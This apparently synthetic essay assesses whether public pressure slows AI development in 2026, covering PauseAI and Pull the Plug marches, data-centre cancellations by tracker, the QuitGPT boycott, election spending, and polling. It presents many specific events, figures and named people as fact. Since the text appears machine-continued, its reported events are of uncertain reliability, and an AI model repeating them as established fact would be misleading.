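PauseAI began in 2023 by demanding a pause in frontier development. Its protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. The February march, which it organised with a new group called Pull the Plug, drew about 300 at its peak. PauseAI UK held another march on 21 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reports roughly 1,000 attendees, while Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports hundreds.

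Pull the Plug followed with its own march on 5 December. *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (News, 2026) reports that Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK supported it. The organisers wanted "people-led regulation", which for Pull the Plug means a citizens' assembly of ordinary people who would hear evidence and make legally binding decisions about AI. Climate campaigners have long asked for similar assemblies but have rarely made much progress.

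In February the marchers demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. By September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had publicly supported a slower pace, which is part of what the marchers wanted. But Amodei gave reasons other than the march, and Altman and Musk said only that they agreed with him. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also called for urgent regulation, but he did so after an AI-enabled cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

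These marches are still small, and even a huge one can fail. About a million people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Britain invaded anyway. The marches may be more useful for bringing campaigners together. Some marchers on 5 December had travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff, and several groups were fighting data centres near their homes.

### Sites

In the United States, opponents of data centres are stopping many more projects than they did two years ago. Estimates differ because trackers count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes projects that opponents only delayed. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports cancellations counted by the company Relae. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion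 in 2026* (2026) use figures from another tracker, Heatmap Pro.

| Period | Projects | Planned investment | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 cancelled | Not given | Heatmap Pro |
| 2025 | At least 25 cancelled | Not given | Heatmap Pro |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2026 | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion | Data Center Watch |
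| July to September 2026 | 16 cancelled | $64 billion | Relae |
| July to September 2026 | Number not given | About $130 billion cancelled | Heatmap Pro |

Adding these rows together could count the same project twice, because it could be delayed in one quarter and cancelled in another. Even for the same quarter, Heatmap Pro's total is twice Relae's. Heatmap Pro says its figure is probably too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose how much they would cost.

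The evidence that public pressure caused the outcome is much stronger here than for the petition or the marches. Local governments formally refused seven of Relae's 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Relae attributes those withdrawals to local opposition too, though developers may also have had trouble getting power or funding.

Some governments now restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a moratorium in Independence County, Arkansas, that will last through 2031, although no developer had applied to build there. New York has a statewide moratorium on new very large data centres. Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections and ordered an audit. A national moratorium would matter more, and Planetizen reports that some leading House Democrats began calling for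 one after the November elections.

It is much less clear that any of this has slowed AI. The projects that opponents stopped in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power, less than 5% of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centres to need by 2035. The 2026 losses are larger. Heatmap Pro counts $260 billion in cancelled investment by the end of September, while the biggest technology companies expected to spend over $800 billion on data centres and AI during the year. But companies would have spread the $260 billion over several years, and can spend some of it elsewhere.

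Suppose a company needs six data centres and applies to build ten. If residents stop four, it can still build the six it needs, but if they stop six, it is two short. Opposition can therefore grow for some time without affecting how much computing a company has, and then reduce it with each further cancellation. Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 472* (2026) notes that cancellations usually come very early, while a developer is buying land or seeking planning permission, so the developer hasn't yet spent much on the site.

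Residents also lose disputes over data centres. The town of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that developers are fighting back and have begun to win.

### Customers and investors

The best-measured boycott followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app about four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. Altman soon admitted that OpenAI had rushed the agreement, and the company added explicit limits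 on using its systems to spy on Americans.

The boycott probably helped to bring about that change, but OpenAI's own staff and many outsiders were criticising the contract at the same time. The boycott had no obvious lasting effect on demand, and by September OpenAI had more than it could handle. Boycotting one company also does little to slow AI if people move to a rival, since someone who replaced ChatGPT with Claude was still paying for frontier development.

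Investors have been even less willing to hold back. Anthropic sold a record amount of stock in November, two months after Coxon told a very large audience that the company was acting irresponsibly.

### Elections

AI companies and their investors funded political committees ahead of the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules in place of state laws, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman. Meta set aside $65 million for state races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. At that point, the committees opposed to strict rules had more than nine times that amount.

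Their advertisements often had little to do with AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. A voter could turn against Bores over Palantir without having any opinion on AI, so a race like his is a poor test of public opinion on AI.

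Campaign spending by the safety side can also backfire. In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First spent more than $1 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary in March. Her opponent criticised the AI money behind her, so the spending may have lost her some votes as well as winning others.

Voters have had a more direct choice on data centres. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, they passed a measure that gives them a say over large tax incentives for developers. By September, 17 ballot measures on data centres had advanced in the 2026 elections, covering issues such as zoning, noise and electricity. Yet Data Center Watch found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decided races, and Planetizen describes the issue's effect in rural counties in November as mixed.

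### Broad support, weakly held

Polls show that many Americans would accept slower progress. In April and May 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The following month the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

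Neither question measures whether people think anyone can change AI's course. Someone could want AI to slow down but skip a march because she thinks marching will make no difference. Both polls also predate the attack on Hugging Face, and opinion has moved quickly on at least one related question. In August 2026 Heatmap Pro and Embold Research found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their homes, whereas a year earlier they were about evenly divided.

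A large majority may still have little influence if few of its members vote on the issue. Suppose 64% of a district's voters oppose superintelligence for now, as in the Future of Life Institute's poll, but only one in fifty of those opponents would change their vote because of it. A representative who ignored them would lose at most 1.3% of the vote. If the industry spent a few million dollars on advertising against her, she might easily lose more than that, so she has more reason to fear the industry than the majority.

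Electricity bills are different because people notice them every month. Uptime Institute cites a Politico poll in which support for a new local data centre would halve if it added $10 to monthly energy bills. Council members who approve a data centre are also likely to meet the residents who pay those bills.

### Pressure or accident

Coxon's resignation on 8 September may not have prompted Amodei to publish *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the 12th, because Amodei had already heard much the same request from several sources by the time Coxon posted. Anthropic had suggested in June that the world should have the option of a pause, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in the summer. On 4 September, the main legislators behind three state AI safety laws also called on the laboratories to slow down together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

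The executives mostly credit accidents and technical progress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei's reasons included the breach and AI's faster progress. These explanations are plausible, but executives also have a reason not to credit protesters, since that would encourage more protests.

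When OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control, it credited civic leaders as well as the two attorneys general. The attorneys general probably mattered more, because they could have gone to court. But charities and former employees had spent months urging them to intervene, so these campaigners may have influenced OpenAI indirectly.

The petition could also have made rivals more confident that others would join a slowdown. Schulman said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows about a concern and knows that everyone else does. When Amodei called for a slower pace, he could already see that OpenAI's chief scientist and hundreds of his rivals' employees had accepted that ways to slow down were needed. That may have made a public call seem less futile, though the petition didn't bind anyone.

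### The harms people can see

Critics of this kind of pressure worry that it will push companies to deal with visible harms and neglect worse ones. People who object to data centres usually complain about noise, land, water and electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Companies can address many of these complaints without slowing AI. Meta, for example, agreed to buy power in Louisiana under a deal that the local utility says will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Most neighbours might not object to a quiet data centre that didn't raise their bills, but a developer could still use it to train the superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears.

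Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that campaigners don't have to choose between present harms and possible catastrophes. That is true while local residents and groups like PauseAI want to stop the same data centre. But residents might drop their opposition in exchange for lower bills, which would gain PauseAI nothing. Still, a town that blocks a data centre because of the noise also prevents thousands of chips from being installed there, at least until the developer finds another site. People worried about extinction may get more help from those residents than from a much smaller group who share their fears.

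Companies can also turn public alarm against their competitors. Willison notes that Anthropic was missing from an industry letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's own. Anthropic responded by warning about misuse and calling for a crackdown on "distillation", the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. It says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and its warnings may be right. But public fear of these models makes it easier to pass rules that would hurt Anthropic's cheaper rivals.

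Mint's *World has to work together* reports that after Coxon's resignation, Amodei told CNN that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the whole industry's speed. Coxon did blame the race more than any one person, and told NBC that he believed Amodei was acting on his principles. But on the day he left, Coxon had also written that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.
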